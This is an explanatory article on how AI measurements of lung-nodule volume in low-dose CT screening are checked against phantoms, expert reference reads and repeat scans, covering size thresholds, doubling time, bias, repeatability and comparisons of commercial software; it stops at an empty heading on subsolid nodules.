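# What AI lung-nodule measurements in screening are checked against: reference reads, reader variability and ground truth

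## Nodule size, screening thresholds and the missing true value

Lung cancer screening is the search for early lung cancer in people who have no symptoms but are at high risk, mainly current and former smokers. Participants have a chest CT at reduced radiation dose, called low-dose CT (LDCT), once a year in most programmes. Two large randomised trials, the American NLST and the Dutch-Belgian NELSON, showed that this screening reduces deaths from lung cancer.

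The scans also show many small spots that are not cancer. A pulmonary nodule is a rounded or irregular opacity in the lung up to 3 cm across; radiologists call anything larger a mass. A solid nodule hides the lung tissue behind it on CT. A subsolid nodule is partly hazy (part-solid) or hazy throughout (ground-glass). *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe* (Prokop, Schaefer-Prokop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the NLST, doctors confirmed cancer in 12 of 3,822 nodules (0.3%) measuring 4 to 6 mm on the first scan and in 46 of 1,959 (2.3%) measuring 7 to 10 mm. No programme could biopsy them all, so radiologists decide what to do next largely from a nodule's size and, once there is a second scan, its growth. AI software now measures both, and judging its accuracy requires something to compare its measurements with.

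### Diameter and volume

The older way to size a nodule is with callipers, two points the reader places on the screen. The reader picks an image slice, measures the nodule's longest diameter and the longest diameter at right angles to it, and averages the two. In an example from Radiology Assistant's *Fleischner 2017 guideline*, a nodule of 8 × 5 mm has a mean diameter of 6.5 mm. Two readers can get different results, partly because they may choose different slices.

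The newer method is to measure volume. In semi-automated measurement, a reader clicks on the nodule, software draws its boundary, and the reader may correct the result. A fully automated system also finds the nodule. The central step in both is segmentation, which means marking the voxels (3D pixels) that belong to the nodule. The marked region is called the mask, and the nodule's volume is the number of voxels in the mask times the volume of one voxel. If a voxel measures 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 mm, a nodule of 100 mm³ fills about 200 of them.

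Most programs start from CT density, which is measured on the Hounsfield scale. Air is −1,000 on this scale, water is 0, and soft tissue is slightly above water. The AI prototype that Lancaster, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested in *Outstanding negative prediction performance of solid pulmonary nodule volume AI* first made a rough outline, using a threshold of −450 units for solid nodules and −200 for the solid part of part-solid ones. It then refined the outline by fitting a deformable surface.

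Diameter can be converted to volume, and volume to diameter, only for a sphere, where V = πd³/6. A 6 mm sphere has a volume of 113 mm³ and a 7 mm sphere has a volume of 180 mm³, so measuring a 6 mm nodule as 7 mm overstates its volume by 59%. The same 1 mm error on a 15 mm nodule overstates its volume by only 21%. Growth is hard to see with callipers because a nodule that doubles in volume gains just 26% in diameter.

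The diameter-to-volume conversion misleads because real nodules are not spheres. Suppose the 8 × 5 mm nodule is 5 mm deep and shaped like an egg. Its volume is about 105 mm³, but a sphere with its mean diameter of 6.5 mm has a volume of 144 mm³. To avoid this, Prokop and colleagues instead convert a measured volume to an "effective diameter", the diameter of a sphere with that volume.

### From size to action

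The difference between 105 and 144 mm³ matters because screening schemes attach actions to fixed cut-offs. In Europe these are usually 100 and 300 mm³, which come from the NELSON trial and a 2017 European position statement. Studies often call this scheme NELSON-plus/EUPS. A solid nodule below 100 mm³ is negative, and the participant waits for the next regular scan. A nodule from 100 to 300 mm³ is indeterminate. Above 300 mm³ it is positive, and the participant is referred to a specialist team. *Performance of volume and diameter thresholds in malignancy prediction of solid nodules* found no more cancer among participants with nodules under 100 mm³ than among those with no nodule, which gives the lower cut-off some support.

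The European Society of Thoracic Imaging (ESTI) has since proposed cut-offs of 100, 250 and 500 mm³, which Snoeckx, Silva and colleagues (2026) set out in *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*. American programmes use Lung-RADS, the American College of Radiology's (ACR) scheme. The volumes in ACR's *Lung RADS 2022* (2022) are 34, 113, 268 and 1,767 mm³, which are the volumes of spheres with diameters of 4, 6, 8 and 15 mm.

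| Solid nodule on the first scan, no suspicious features | Next regular scan | Earlier repeat scan | Referral or diagnostic work-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELSON-plus/EUPS | under 100 mm³ | 100–300 mm³ | over 300 mm³ |
| ESTI | under 100 mm³ | 100 to under 250 mm³ at 6 months; 250 to under 500 mm³ at 3 months | 500 mm³ and over |
| Lung-RADS v2022 | under 113 mm³ | 113 to under 268 mm³ at 6 months; 268 to under 1,767 mm³ at 3 months | 1,767 mm³ and over |

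The 34 mm³ cut-off applies to solid nodules that are new since an earlier scan. Participants with a new solid nodule smaller than 34 mm³ stay on yearly scans, while those with one from 34 to under 113 mm³ have their next scan after six months.

A nodule of 400 mm³ therefore leads to a referral under the 2017 European scheme but to another scan in three months under the other two. Even within Lung-RADS, the category can depend on whether diameter or volume is used. The egg-shaped nodule above is due for a scan in six months based on its mean diameter of 6.5 mm, but in a year based on its volume of 105 mm³.

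Many nodules are close to these thresholds in size. *LUCQUE* (Topalis, Lemaréchal and colleagues, 2026) describes first-round scans of 1,678 people screened in Québec, on which a radiologist outlined 1,776 nodules. The median volume was 89 mm³, and half of the nodules were between 56 and 159 mm³. Of the 1,661 solid nodules, 571 were larger than 113 mm³ and 188 were larger than 268 mm³. Because the median is so close to 100 mm³, a modest measurement error is enough to move many people across that threshold.

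### Growth

Growth depends on two measurements and so on two errors. The usual summary is the volume doubling time (VDT), the number of days a nodule would take to double in volume at its measured rate:

VDT = t · ln 2 / ln(V₂/V₁)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the volumes on the earlier and later scans, and t is the number of days between them. The formula assumes exponential growth, which Prokop and colleagues consider a fair description of most lung tumours. A common cut-off is a doubling time of 400 days, and faster growth leads to referral. *UK Lung Cancer RCT Pilot Screening Trial* reports that the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial (UKLS) used this cut-off.

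If a nodule measures 100 mm³ and then 130 mm³ 90 days later, its VDT is 238 days, well inside the range for referral. If the second measurement were 115 mm³, the VDT would be 446 days and the participant would stay in follow-up. Volumes of 115 mm³ and 130 mm³ differ by a quarter of a millimetre in effective diameter. The VDT is infinite if the second volume equals the first, and negative if it is smaller.

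Measurement error matters less when scans are further apart. A nodule with a true VDT of 400 days grows by about 17% in 90 days and 88% in a year, so a 15% error is nearly as large as the growth over 90 days but much smaller than the growth over a year. ESTI therefore uses a VDT cut-off of 250 days at a three-month scan, 400 at six months and 500 at twelve. The three-month cut-off in effect requires 28% growth.

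NELSON defined growth as a volume increase of at least 25%, whereas Lung-RADS requires mean diameter to increase by more than 1.5 mm within twelve months. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022) examined this difference in *Determination of the optimum definition of growth evaluation for indeterminate pulmonary nodules*. The ACR document gives "> 2 mm³" as the volume equivalent of its 1.5 mm threshold, but that is the volume of a sphere 1.5 mm wide. A nodule that grows from 6 to 7.5 mm in diameter gains 108 mm³, so studies that apply the Lung-RADS growth rule to volumes have to state how they converted the threshold.

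### Why a living nodule has no true size

Nobody knows the true volume of a nodule in a living person, so none of these numbers can be checked against it. Better equipment would only partly solve this.

Some of the difficulty comes from blur. A voxel at the edge of a nodule contains both nodule and air-filled lung, so its density falls between the two. The software includes it in the mask or leaves it out according to a density cut-off that a programmer chose. This matters most for small nodules, because the edge makes up more of their volume. The outermost half-millimetre of a 6 mm sphere, less than the width of one voxel, holds 42% of its volume. The settings that turn raw scanner data into images also sharpen or soften the edge, which is one reason Snoeckx and colleagues want them kept constant from scan to scan.

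Many nodules touch a blood vessel or the pleura, the membrane around the lung. Both have about the same density as the nodule, so software may include part of them and overestimate the nodule's size. A careful reader will exclude the vessel but has to judge where to draw the boundary, because the scan doesn't show exactly where the vessel ends and the nodule begins.

Breathing stretches and shrinks the lung, so the same nodule can measure differently on two scans taken 15 minutes apart, according to *Interobserver Variability in Manual Versus Semi-Automatic CT Assessments*. It is unclear how much this matters. Snoeckx and colleagues cite an experiment on 20 patients in which the depth of the breath had only a weak effect. Still, a "true volume" would have to be the volume at a stated level of inspiration.

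Ground-glass nodules are the hardest to measure because experts have no agreed boundary to look for. These nodules differ little in density from the lung around them and may fade into it gradually. Whether a ground-glass component is visible at all can depend on the scan. Snoeckx and colleagues show a 60-year-old woman whose low-dose scan revealed a 7 mm solid nodule in the wall of a cyst; a standard-dose scan before surgery also showed a ground-glass component. Prokop and colleagues describe other nodules that are difficult to measure, including cystic and cavitary nodules, for which it is unclear whether the hole counts towards the size, and nodules that have collapsed the lung beside them and so no longer have a visible margin.

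Measuring nodules after surgery does not provide a reliable true size for comparison. Surgeons remove only a small minority of nodules, the suspicious ones, and removed lung tissue has lost the air that held it in shape.

### Three questions and their vocabulary

Without a true value, researchers must use a substitute. The appropriate one depends on whether they are checking the nodule's measured size, its management category or a diagnosis of cancer.

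The size of a measurement error doesn't determine whether the nodule is put in the right category. Under the European scheme, software that reads 95 mm³ against a reference of 105 mm³ is only about 10% off but puts the participant in the wrong category, while a reading of 150 mm³ against a reference of 250 mm³ is 40% off but gives the right one. Even an accurate measurement doesn't establish whether a nodule is cancer. In the UKLS data analysed in *AI performance for nodule volume doubling time* (2026), an expert panel had classed five of nine cancers as negative, mainly because they measured under 100 mm³, and it may have measured all five correctly.

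Checking a size measurement requires an object of known volume. Checking a nodule's size category requires only a defensible decision about which side of the cut-off the nodule falls on. Lancaster and colleagues used the decisions of a panel, which placed the largest solid nodule at or above 100 mm³ in 83 of 283 participants. Establishing whether a nodule is cancer requires a tissue diagnosis or long follow-up. The European Society of Radiology's *ESR Statement on the Validation of Imaging Biomarkers* similarly treats precision, accuracy and clinical relationship as separate things to establish for imaging measurements in general.

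Bias is the average amount by which a measurement is too large or too small. It can be proportional, say 20% too much on every nodule, or fixed, say 20 mm³ too much. A constant proportional bias doesn't change the volume doubling time (VDT), because it multiplies both volumes by the same factor, but a 20% bias raises a nodule of 85 mm³ to 102 mm³, which is over the European cut-off. A fixed bias distorts both size and growth. If 20 mm³ of vessel is added to each scan, the nodule that grew from 100 to 130 mm³ has an apparent VDT of 280 days instead of 238.

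Repeatability is how closely measurements agree when someone measures the same thing again under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the reader, scanner, settings or software changes. Prokop and colleagues express repeatability as a coefficient, RC = 1.96 · √2 · σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single measurement. In 95% of cases, two measurements of an unchanged nodule should differ by less than the RC. They assume an RC of 15% for well-segmented nodules, which means a single volume measurement is uncertain by about ±11%. A small RC does not show that bias is small, because software that includes the same stretch of vessel every time gives consistent volumes that are too large.

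Limits of agreement are the mean difference between two measurements of the same nodules, plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. About 95% of the differences are expected to fall within them. If software measurements average 5% higher than a radiologist's and the standard deviation of the differences is 10%, the limits run from about −15% to +25%. That range reflects the radiologist's errors as well as the software's, since even experienced readers vary.

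The terms for what AI measurements are checked against are much less settled. The UKLS analysis called its expert panel the "reference standard" and tissue diagnosis the "gold standard". *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* used "ground truth" for its own coding of nodules by size and appearance. *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on volumetric accuracy and image quality* used the same term for volumes obtained from high-dose images. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, advise researchers to replace both "gold standard" and "ground truth" with "reference standard", because "ground truth" implies a certainty that medical labels often lack.

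Their advice is sound for patients, but it loses a useful distinction. A reference standard is what a study treats as the right answer when scoring a reader or an AI system. A gold standard is the best reference standard available for a stated question, and it may contain errors. The term "ground truth" is worth reserving for the actual value of a quantity when someone knows it independently of the scan, as the maker of an artificial nodule does.

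## Phantom studies: artificial nodules of known size

A phantom is a model of the chest that holds artificial nodules. Researchers scan it as they would a patient, then compare the software's volume measurements with the nodules' true volumes, which they know without scanning them.

### How a phantom study works

The artificial nodules are usually plastic spheres 3 to 12 mm across. Solid ones typically have a density of +100 Hounsfield units, and ground-glass ones −630 or −800. Many groups place them in the Lungman, a commercial model of a male torso with artificial ribs, spine, heart and lung vessels.

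The next step is to establish each nodule's volume. *Comparability of Pulmonary Nodule Size Measurements among Different Scanners and Protocols* (2023) used the manufacturer's figures. *Optimal Dose Levels in Screening Chest CT for Unimpaired Detection and Volumetry* (2013) measured the nodules themselves with a micrometer in three directions and calculated V = π·d₁·d₂·d₃/6. Small deviations in diameter matter because a nominally 5 mm sphere that is really 5.1 mm wide has 6% more volume.

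Design figures can be further off than that. In *Hybrid phantom for lung CT*, Costa, Ruiz Boiset and colleagues (2025) printed nodules in three materials and checked them in a micro-CT scanner with voxels of about 0.03 mm. Nodules designed to be 154 mm³ measured 152 to 154 mm³ in two of the materials, but the two printed in polystyrene measured 189 and 190 mm³. Software that measured the polystyrene nodules correctly would therefore appear to overestimate their volume by 23% if checked against the design. The micro-CT volumes were themselves uncertain by about 10% at this size, because someone had to draw a boundary on the image.

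The researchers then scan the phantom at several radiation doses and use several reconstruction methods to turn the raw data from each scan into images. Filtered back projection is the older method, iterative reconstruction suppresses more noise, and the newest methods use deep learning. A setting called the kernel controls how smooth or sharp the image is. Radiation doesn't harm a phantom, so one set of nodules can yield hundreds of image series.

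Finally, the software measures the nodules and the researchers calculate the percentage error, either with its sign or without:

signed error = 100 · (measured − true) / true

absolute error = 100 · |measured − true| / true

If software measures a 100 mm³ nodule as 110 mm³ on one scan and 90 mm³ on another, the mean signed error, or bias, is zero and the mean absolute error is 10%. Because the mean absolute error combines bias with scatter, a value of 10% could describe software that always measures 10% too high or software that is right on average but varies from scan to scan. Only the scan-to-scan variation would distort a volume doubling time.

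### A deep-learning system and a semi-automated tool

*Will I change nodule management recommendations if I change my CAD system?* (Peters, Christe and colleagues, 2023) compared two commercial computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) products, Infervision's deep-learning system InferRead CT Lung and Siemens's Lung CAD, an established program with semi-automated measurement. The researchers made 59 random arrangements of nodules in a Lungman phantom, with 178 solid and 148 ground-glass nodules in all, and scanned each arrangement at three X-ray tube voltages. They attached every nodule to a simulated vessel.

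| Nodule | True volume | Deep-learning system: mean signed error (SD) | Semi-automated tool: mean signed error (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid, 5 mm | 65.5 mm³ | +12.2% (20.8) | +2.8% (8.3) |
| Solid, 8 mm | 268.1 mm³ | +1.3% (13.5) | −2.8% (11.5) |
| Solid, 10 mm | 523.6 mm³ | −3.6% (14.0) | +1.5% (13.3) |
| Solid, 12 mm | 904.8 mm³ | −12.1% (15.3) | −0.3% (8.0) |
| Ground-glass, 5 mm | 65.5 mm³ | +25.6% (44.8) | +81.0% (47.6) |
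| Ground-glass, 8 mm | 268.1 mm³ | +9.0% (10.7) | +28.0% (22.8) |
| Ground-glass, 10 mm | 523.6 mm³ | +7.6% (14.3) | +20.6% (15.0) |
| Ground-glass, 12 mm | 904.8 mm³ | +6.8% (17.2) | +21.2% (15.5) |

Across all solid nodules at 120 kV, the deep-learning system's mean error was only 1.3%, because its overestimates of small nodules offset its underestimates of large ones. A bias that changes with size affects measured growth. If a nodule grew from 5 to 8 mm in a year, its true doubling time would be 180 days, but the system's average errors at those sizes would give 194 days.

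Even the figure of −12.1% for 12 mm nodules is misleading, because the measurements fell into two clusters, one accurate and one clearly too small. Neither the nodules' location nor their number per phantom explained the split. Peters and colleagues suspected that the cause was the data used to calibrate the software, which contained mainly nodules under 6 mm. That could explain why the software underestimated large nodules, but not why it measured some of them correctly.

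Both products overestimated the volume of ground-glass nodules. On average, the semi-automated tool measured a 65.5 mm³ nodule as 119 mm³, and the deep-learning system measured it as 82 mm³. Switching from the deep-learning system to the semi-automated tool between two scans could make an unchanged nodule appear to have grown by 44%.

The tube voltage made no clear difference for solid nodules. For ground-glass nodules, the deep-learning system's mean error was 6% at 80 kV and 17% at 120 kV. This comparison may favor the lower voltage, because the system failed to detect 19 of the 326 nodules at 80 kV, and measurement error could not be calculated for nodules it missed.

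### From volume error to management category

Peters and colleagues also assigned each solid nodule a Lung-RADS category from its measured volume. The category was correct for 154 of 174 nodules (88.5%) measured by the deep-learning system and 142 of 178 (79.8%) measured by the semi-automated tool, although the semi-automated tool measured solid nodules more accurately.

The sizes of the nodules explain this. At 268.1 mm³, the 8 mm nodules are almost exactly at the Lung-RADS cut-off of 268 mm³. Even a tiny underestimate therefore puts an 8 mm nodule in the wrong category, while a moderate overestimate leaves it in the right one. On average, the deep-learning system slightly overestimated these nodules and the semi-automated tool underestimated them. Software that measured every solid nodule 10% too large would have scored 100%. The two products disagreed on the category of 26 nodules, and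 24 of those were 8 mm wide.

The ranking would probably reverse with the European cut-off of 300 mm³. An 8 mm nodule is measured above that cut-off when software overestimates its volume by 12%. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, the means and standard deviations in the table imply that this would happen to about 22% of 8 mm nodules with the deep-learning system and 10% with the semi-automated tool. The phantom is of little use for testing the 100 mm³ cut-off, near which many screening nodules lie, because its closest nodules measure 65.5 mm³ and software would have to overestimate them by 53% to exceed the cut-off.

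For the ground-glass nodules, by contrast, large measurement errors had no effect on management. Lung-RADS classes pure ground-glass nodules up to 30 mm in diameter as low-risk, so both products put all the ground-glass nodules in the correct category, including those that the semi-automated tool overestimated by 81%.

*Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested more products on a wider range of nodules. The researchers placed 71 solid, 59 ground-glass and 39 part-solid nodules in 60 arrangements of a Lungman phantom. They scanned each arrangement at three doses and reconstructed the images with two kernels and three reconstruction methods, producing 1,080 image sets. Four radiologists also measured the nodules by hand.

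| Measured by | Mean absolute volume error | Correct Lung-RADS category |
|---|---|---|
| InferRead CT Lung | 33.1% | 55.2% |
| Siemens Lung CAD, semi-automated measurement | 13.9% | 80.8% |
| uAI-ChestCare | 9.7% | 57.0% |
| LungDoc | 29.4% | 69.4% |
| Radiologists, original CT images | 15.0% | 85.5% |

uAI-ChestCare had the smallest volume error but chose the correct category for little more than half of the nodules. Lung-RADS applies different size limits to solid, part-solid and ground-glass nodules, and the three fully automated systems often got the type wrong. They labelled some solid nodules as calcified, which lowers the category, and some ground-glass nodules as part-solid, which can raise it. The Siemens product avoided this problem partly because two radiology interns worked out the categories from its measurements.

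Volume errors were largest for part-solid nodules, averaging 55% for InferRead and 44% for LungDoc. InferRead's mean absolute error on solid nodules was 27%. Based on the figures from Peters and colleagues, it would be roughly 10 to 20% for the same product, again assuming normally distributed errors. Chen and colleagues used a different scanner and included 3 mm nodules, and the software version may have differed too. Phantom results therefore depend on the software version and set-up as well as the product.

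### Dose and reconstruction

In *Volumetric assessment of solid pulmonary nodules on ultralow-dose CT*, Eberhard, Stocker and colleagues (2019) scanned a phantom at a standard dose of 2.03 milligray (mGy) and at an eighth, a twentieth and a seventieth of that dose. The phantom contained 15 solid spheres, 4 to 10 mm wide, surrounded by cork granules that imitated lung tissue. The team reconstructed every scan with filtered back projection and with two strengths of iterative reconstruction, and repeated the whole procedure on three days. One observer measured the spheres with semi-automated software, and the team compared the results with volumes from the phantom's construction drawing.

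The mean absolute error was 6.0%, 6.1% and 6.3% on the three days. The difference between the first two days was −0.1% ± 4.3%, but this figure compares the sizes of the errors, not the volumes, so it can make the measurements look more repeatable than they are. If a nodule measures 5% too large one day and 5% too small the next, its absolute error is 5% both times and the difference is zero, even though the measured volume has fallen by almost 10%.

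Dose had little effect until it became extremely low. At a twentieth of the standard dose, the mean absolute error rose by 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 1.5), so any average loss of accuracy on these spheres was small. At a seventieth, it rose by 3.4 points. Strong iterative reconstruction added 1.8 points overall, but at the lowest dose iterative reconstruction reduced the error. With filtered back projection, the error ranged from 2.8% at the standard dose to 9.3% at the lowest dose, which were the lowest and highest errors of any combination. The nodules' density also affected the error, even though all were solid and ranged only from 20 to 80 Hounsfield units.

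The differences in measured volume also depended on nodule diameter, and for the smallest nodules they were much larger than the averages suggest. Eberhard and colleagues compared each volume with that of the same nodule on the standard scan and found differences from −29.5% to +23.4% for 4 mm nodules at the lowest dose. Their published formula divides the difference by the sum of the two volumes, so it gives smaller figures than an ordinary percentage change. As ordinary percentage changes, the extremes are a volume 46% smaller and one 61% larger than on the standard scan. The Lung-RADS cut-off for new solid nodules is also 4 mm.

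In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the radiologists' mean absolute error rose from 12.6% at the standard dose to 18.8% at the ultra-low dose, but the AI systems' errors fell. InferRead's went from 37.3% to 29.5%, and the Siemens product's from 15.7% to 12.4%. There is no obvious reason why the noisier low-dose images should help, but these results are a reason not to assume that software responds to dose as people do.

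Deep learning can also affect a measurement earlier, when the CT images are reconstructed. *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on volumetric accuracy and image quality* describes a test with 18 printed solid nodules, 4 to 9 mm wide, in smooth, lobulated and spiculated (spiky) versions. The researchers scanned them at six doses and used two kernels and four reconstruction settings, which gave 48 CT series. Five radiologists measured the nodules on every series with semi-automated software and did not correct its outlines. At doses below 1 mGy, deep-learning reconstruction reduced the volume error by up to 33% with the soft kernel and up to 52% with the sharp one, compared with iterative reconstruction. These reductions are relative, so a 52% reduction would turn a 10% error into one of about 5%.

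Siddiki, Gallego Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment*, tested 13 combinations of settings with their own semi-automated program, which does not use AI. They found no overall difference between deep-learning and iterative reconstruction, but they scanned at 1.5 mGy, above the doses at which deep learning had helped most. The kernel had a large effect, especially with thick slices. With 2.5 mm slices, the mean error for solid nodules was +5.9% with the sharp kernel and −7.1% with the standard one, so changing from the standard to the sharp kernel between two scans would make an unchanged nodule appear to grow by 14%. With 1.25 mm slices, the same change would make it appear to grow by only 3%.

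The sharp kernel gave larger errors in the deep-learning reconstruction study but smaller errors for solid nodules in the tests by Siddiki and colleagues. The two studies used different measurement software, so a site cannot rely on phantom results from another program to choose a kernel. Siddiki and colleagues also chose their program's density cut-offs using the same scans they then tested it on, which probably made its errors look smaller.

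Software can fail to measure very small nodules accurately, whatever the settings. Siddiki and colleagues' program could not reliably measure 3 mm ground-glass nodules. In *Effect of Scanning and Reconstruction Parameters on Three Dimensional Volume* (2017), another program measured 5 and 10 mm nodules to within 3% on average but measured 2.5 mm nodules at about twice their true volume.

### When the reference volume comes from a scan

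A phantom study can still lack ground truth if its reference volumes come from CT. In the deep-learning reconstruction study, each reference volume was the average of five radiologists' measurements on a high-dose (11 mGy) scan. For the smooth 8 mm nodule, this average was 282.5 mm³, while the formula for a sphere gives 268.1 mm³. The CT reference was larger than the formula volume for all six smooth nodules, by 1.5 to 5.4%.

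The choice between these references can change the size of an error and even its direction. If software measures the 8 mm nodule as 275 mm³ on a low-dose scan, the result is 2.6% too high by the formula but 2.7% too low by the CT reference. A measurement of 300 mm³ is 12% too high by the formula but only 6% too high by the CT reference.

It isn't clear which reference is closer to the truth. The printer may have made the nodules slightly too large, as happened with the polystyrene ones, or the software may have overestimated them. The radiologists agreed closely, but they all used the same program, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. If that program adds a thin rim to every nodule at both high and low dose, the rim is part of the reference and the calculated error is zero.

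The study therefore measured how far low-dose volumes differed from high-dose volumes obtained with the same software. That is enough to compare reconstruction methods. The reference images were made with iterative reconstruction, which should if anything have favoured that method, so deep learning's advantage is more convincing. But the percentages are not the software's total error. Costa and colleagues came closer to measuring total error by using micro-CT as the reference for ordinary CT scans. The errors they found for solid nodules ranged from almost zero to 25% and were largest for the smallest nodules.

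### From phantom to patient

Phantom scans can establish how much bias a given software version has on simple shapes, and how much that bias changes when only one scan setting changes. Siddiki and colleagues don't expect their error percentages to apply to patients. They argue that their ranking of settings is more reliable, because the phantom's simplifications affect every setting equally.

With the soft kernel, deep-learning reconstruction reduced the error for smooth printed nodules of every size, but sometimes increased it for lobulated and spiculated ones. A ranking based on spheres may therefore not hold for the irregular nodules that worry radiologists most.

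Manual measurement also looks more accurate on spheres, because their volume can be calculated exactly from their diameter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped their radiologists, so the 15.0% error in manual reading is a poor benchmark for AI in patients.

Phantom nodules also simplify density. A commercial part-solid nodule is typically a uniform core inside a uniform, sharp-edged sphere. In *Part-solid pulmonary nodule phantoms with realistic morphology and densities* (2025), D'hondt, Buytaert and colleagues copied the shapes of patients' nodules and printed fine lattices to imitate different densities of ground glass. Seventeen radiologists trying to tell the printed nodules from real ones were right 53.5% of the time, little better than guessing. They saw the nodules with the surrounding lung blanked out, and the study did not test the accuracy of volume measurement.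 *ESR Essentials* (2025), a set of European screening recommendations, still describes the reliability of volume software on subsolid nodules as poorly studied.

The nodules' surroundings are simpler than in a patient, too. The standard Lungman has air in place of lung tissue, and no fissures between the lobes. *Towards a more realistic anthropomorphic chest phantom using 3D‐printed and cork‐integrated components* (2025) describes filling that space with layers of cork and placing the nodules between them. Peters and colleagues included nodules touching vessels, but Eberhard and colleagues had none touching the pleura or near the centre of the chest. Such a phantom cannot show how often software includes neighbouring tissue in a patient's nodule.

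A phantom also does not breathe or have a heartbeat. AuntMinnieEurope's *3d volumetry shows promise in lung but requires care* reports that the measured volume of a small nodule can vary by more than 30% during the cardiac cycle. Measurements therefore vary more between repeat scans of a patient than between repeat scans of a motionless phantom.

Poor results on phantoms don't necessarily carry over to patients either. Developers train most AI systems on patients' scans, which contain almost nothing like a perfectly smooth, uniform sphere. This may be why some systems classified solid phantom nodules as calcified. If so, the error could be less common in patients, but only tests on patients can show whether it is.

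Henschke, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2016), in *Tumor volume measurement error using computed tomography imaging*, scanned a small phantom containing a Teflon sphere together with each participant in a lung cancer drug trial. Because they knew the sphere's size, they could measure the scanner's bias and random error during each patient's scan, but they could not check whether the software had found the edge of the tumour.

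## Repeat scans: variation without a true value

Repeat scans can be used to test measurement software on patients' own nodules without knowing the nodules' true size. A radiographer scans a person, asks them to get off the table, and scans them again a few minutes later with the same settings. Researchers often call this a "coffee-break" study. Even a cancer that doubles in volume every 100 days grows by about 0.005% in ten minutes, so any difference between the two measurements is almost entirely error.

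A repeat scan captures a new breath, a slightly different position on the table, another point in the heartbeat and new image noise. Running AI software twice on the same scan misses this variation, and a program that always returns the same volume for the same images would appear to have no error. Repeat scans expose participants to extra radiation, which is one reason these studies are small.

### From two scans to a growth threshold

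Suppose a nodule's true volume is T, the software has a constant bias b, and the two scans add random errors e₁ and e₂:

V₁ = T + b + e₁

V₂ = T + b + e₂

V₂ − V₁ = e₂ − e₁

The true volume cancels out, which is why the method works without it. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the variance of the difference is σ² + σ² = 2σ², and its standard deviation is √2·σ. With normally distributed errors, 95% of differences then lie within 1.96 of these standard deviations of zero. That is where the formula for the repeatability coefficient (RC) comes from:

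RC = 1.96 · √2 · σ ≈ 2.77σ

Researchers estimate σ, the within-nodule standard deviation, from the differences d between the paired measurements of n nodules, using σ² = Σd²/(2n). They usually express each difference as a percentage of the nodule's mean volume, because errors in cubic millimetres tend to increase with size. If the two measurements of every nodule differed by 8%, σ would be 5.7% and the repeatability coefficient (RC) would be 15.7%.

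The RC serves as the smallest change that counts as growth. Measurement error alone makes about 2.5% of unchanged nodules appear to grow by more than the RC, and another 2.5% appear to shrink by more than it. A programme that follows 1,000 unchanged nodules should therefore expect about 25 false alarms for growth. An increase smaller than the RC may be real, but two scans are not enough to distinguish it from error.

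### Solid nodules and the 25% rule

*Defining growth in small pulmonary nodules using volumetry* (Bartlett, Kemp and colleagues, 2021) traces NELSON's 25% growth threshold to older coffee-break studies, mainly of metastases (tumours that have spread to the lung from elsewhere). In one of these, *Inherent variability of CT lung nodule measurements in vivo* (2006), researchers scanned patients three times in a session and measured 43 nodules with semi-automated software. The volumes varied by ±25.6% between scans, while changing the reader made almost no difference.

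Gietema, Schaefer-Prokop and colleagues (2007), in *Pulmonary Nodules*, measured 218 solid nodules on two low-dose scans of patients with known metastases. The limits of agreement were −21.2% to +23.8% overall but differed greatly by nodule shape. The software outlined all 106 spherical nodules completely, and their limits were −11.9% to +12.4%. It missed part of each of the 112 irregular nodules, and their limits were −26.8% to +30.0%. Gietema and colleagues therefore suggested a growth threshold of 15% for spherical nodules and 30% for irregular ones. Even the irregular nodules were fairly easy cases, since none touched a vessel or the pleura.

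Bartlett and colleagues tested whether 25% was right for the small nodules that screening finds, which tend to be less smooth and round than metastases. They gave 45 adults two low-dose scans on the same scanner, 2 to 13 minutes apart, and analysed 100 solid nodules of about 30 to 170 mm³. Although 65 of the nodules had irregular margins, the limits of agreement were only −16.4% to +14.6%. Newer scanners and software may explain the improvement. A second radiologist obtained the same volume for 95 of the 100 nodules.

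They concluded that an increase of more than 15% may be real growth, but their data suggest that this cut-off is slightly low. They subtracted the later volume from the earlier one and divided by the mean of the two, so the limit of −16.4% corresponds to apparent growth. Calculated as a percentage of the first volume, as a radiologist would do at follow-up, that growth is 17.9%. If the errors are normally distributed, about 5% of unchanged nodules would appear to grow by more than 15%, and fewer than 0.5% by more than 25%.

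Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on the follow-up they lead to. Bartlett and colleagues would use the 15% threshold to arrange an earlier scan, not a biopsy. They calculated that treating growth of 15 to 24% in three months as stability could delay investigation of 115 to 150 mm³ nodules by up to six months. They thought a 25% threshold might still be appropriate for larger nodules or when scan settings have changed.

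Some studies found larger differences. *In vivo repeatability of automated volume calculations of small pulmonary nodules* reported volume differences of up to 60% between two low-dose scans and up to 40% between two standard-dose scans. Neither nodule shape nor size explained the variation, which is hard to reconcile with the large effect of shape that Gietema and colleagues found. The heartbeat can also change measured volumes substantially. *Variability of pulmonary nodule volumetry on coronary CT angiograms* compared the volumes of 195 nodules with the heart contracted and relaxed, and found limits of agreement of −47.0% to +52.3%. However, these were heart scans, which mainly show the part of the lung that the heart moves most.

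Researchers can avoid the extra radiation by using existing scans of nodules that have not changed for years. *Variation in Screening CT-Detected Nodule Volumetry as a Function of Size* (2017) used solid nodules that had stayed stable on at least three scans over two years. The weakness of this design is that stability has to be judged from the scans themselves. A slowly growing nodule may be counted as stable, so its growth is mistaken for measurement error, and a stable nodule with a large measurement error may be excluded.

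### Subsolid nodules measured by hand

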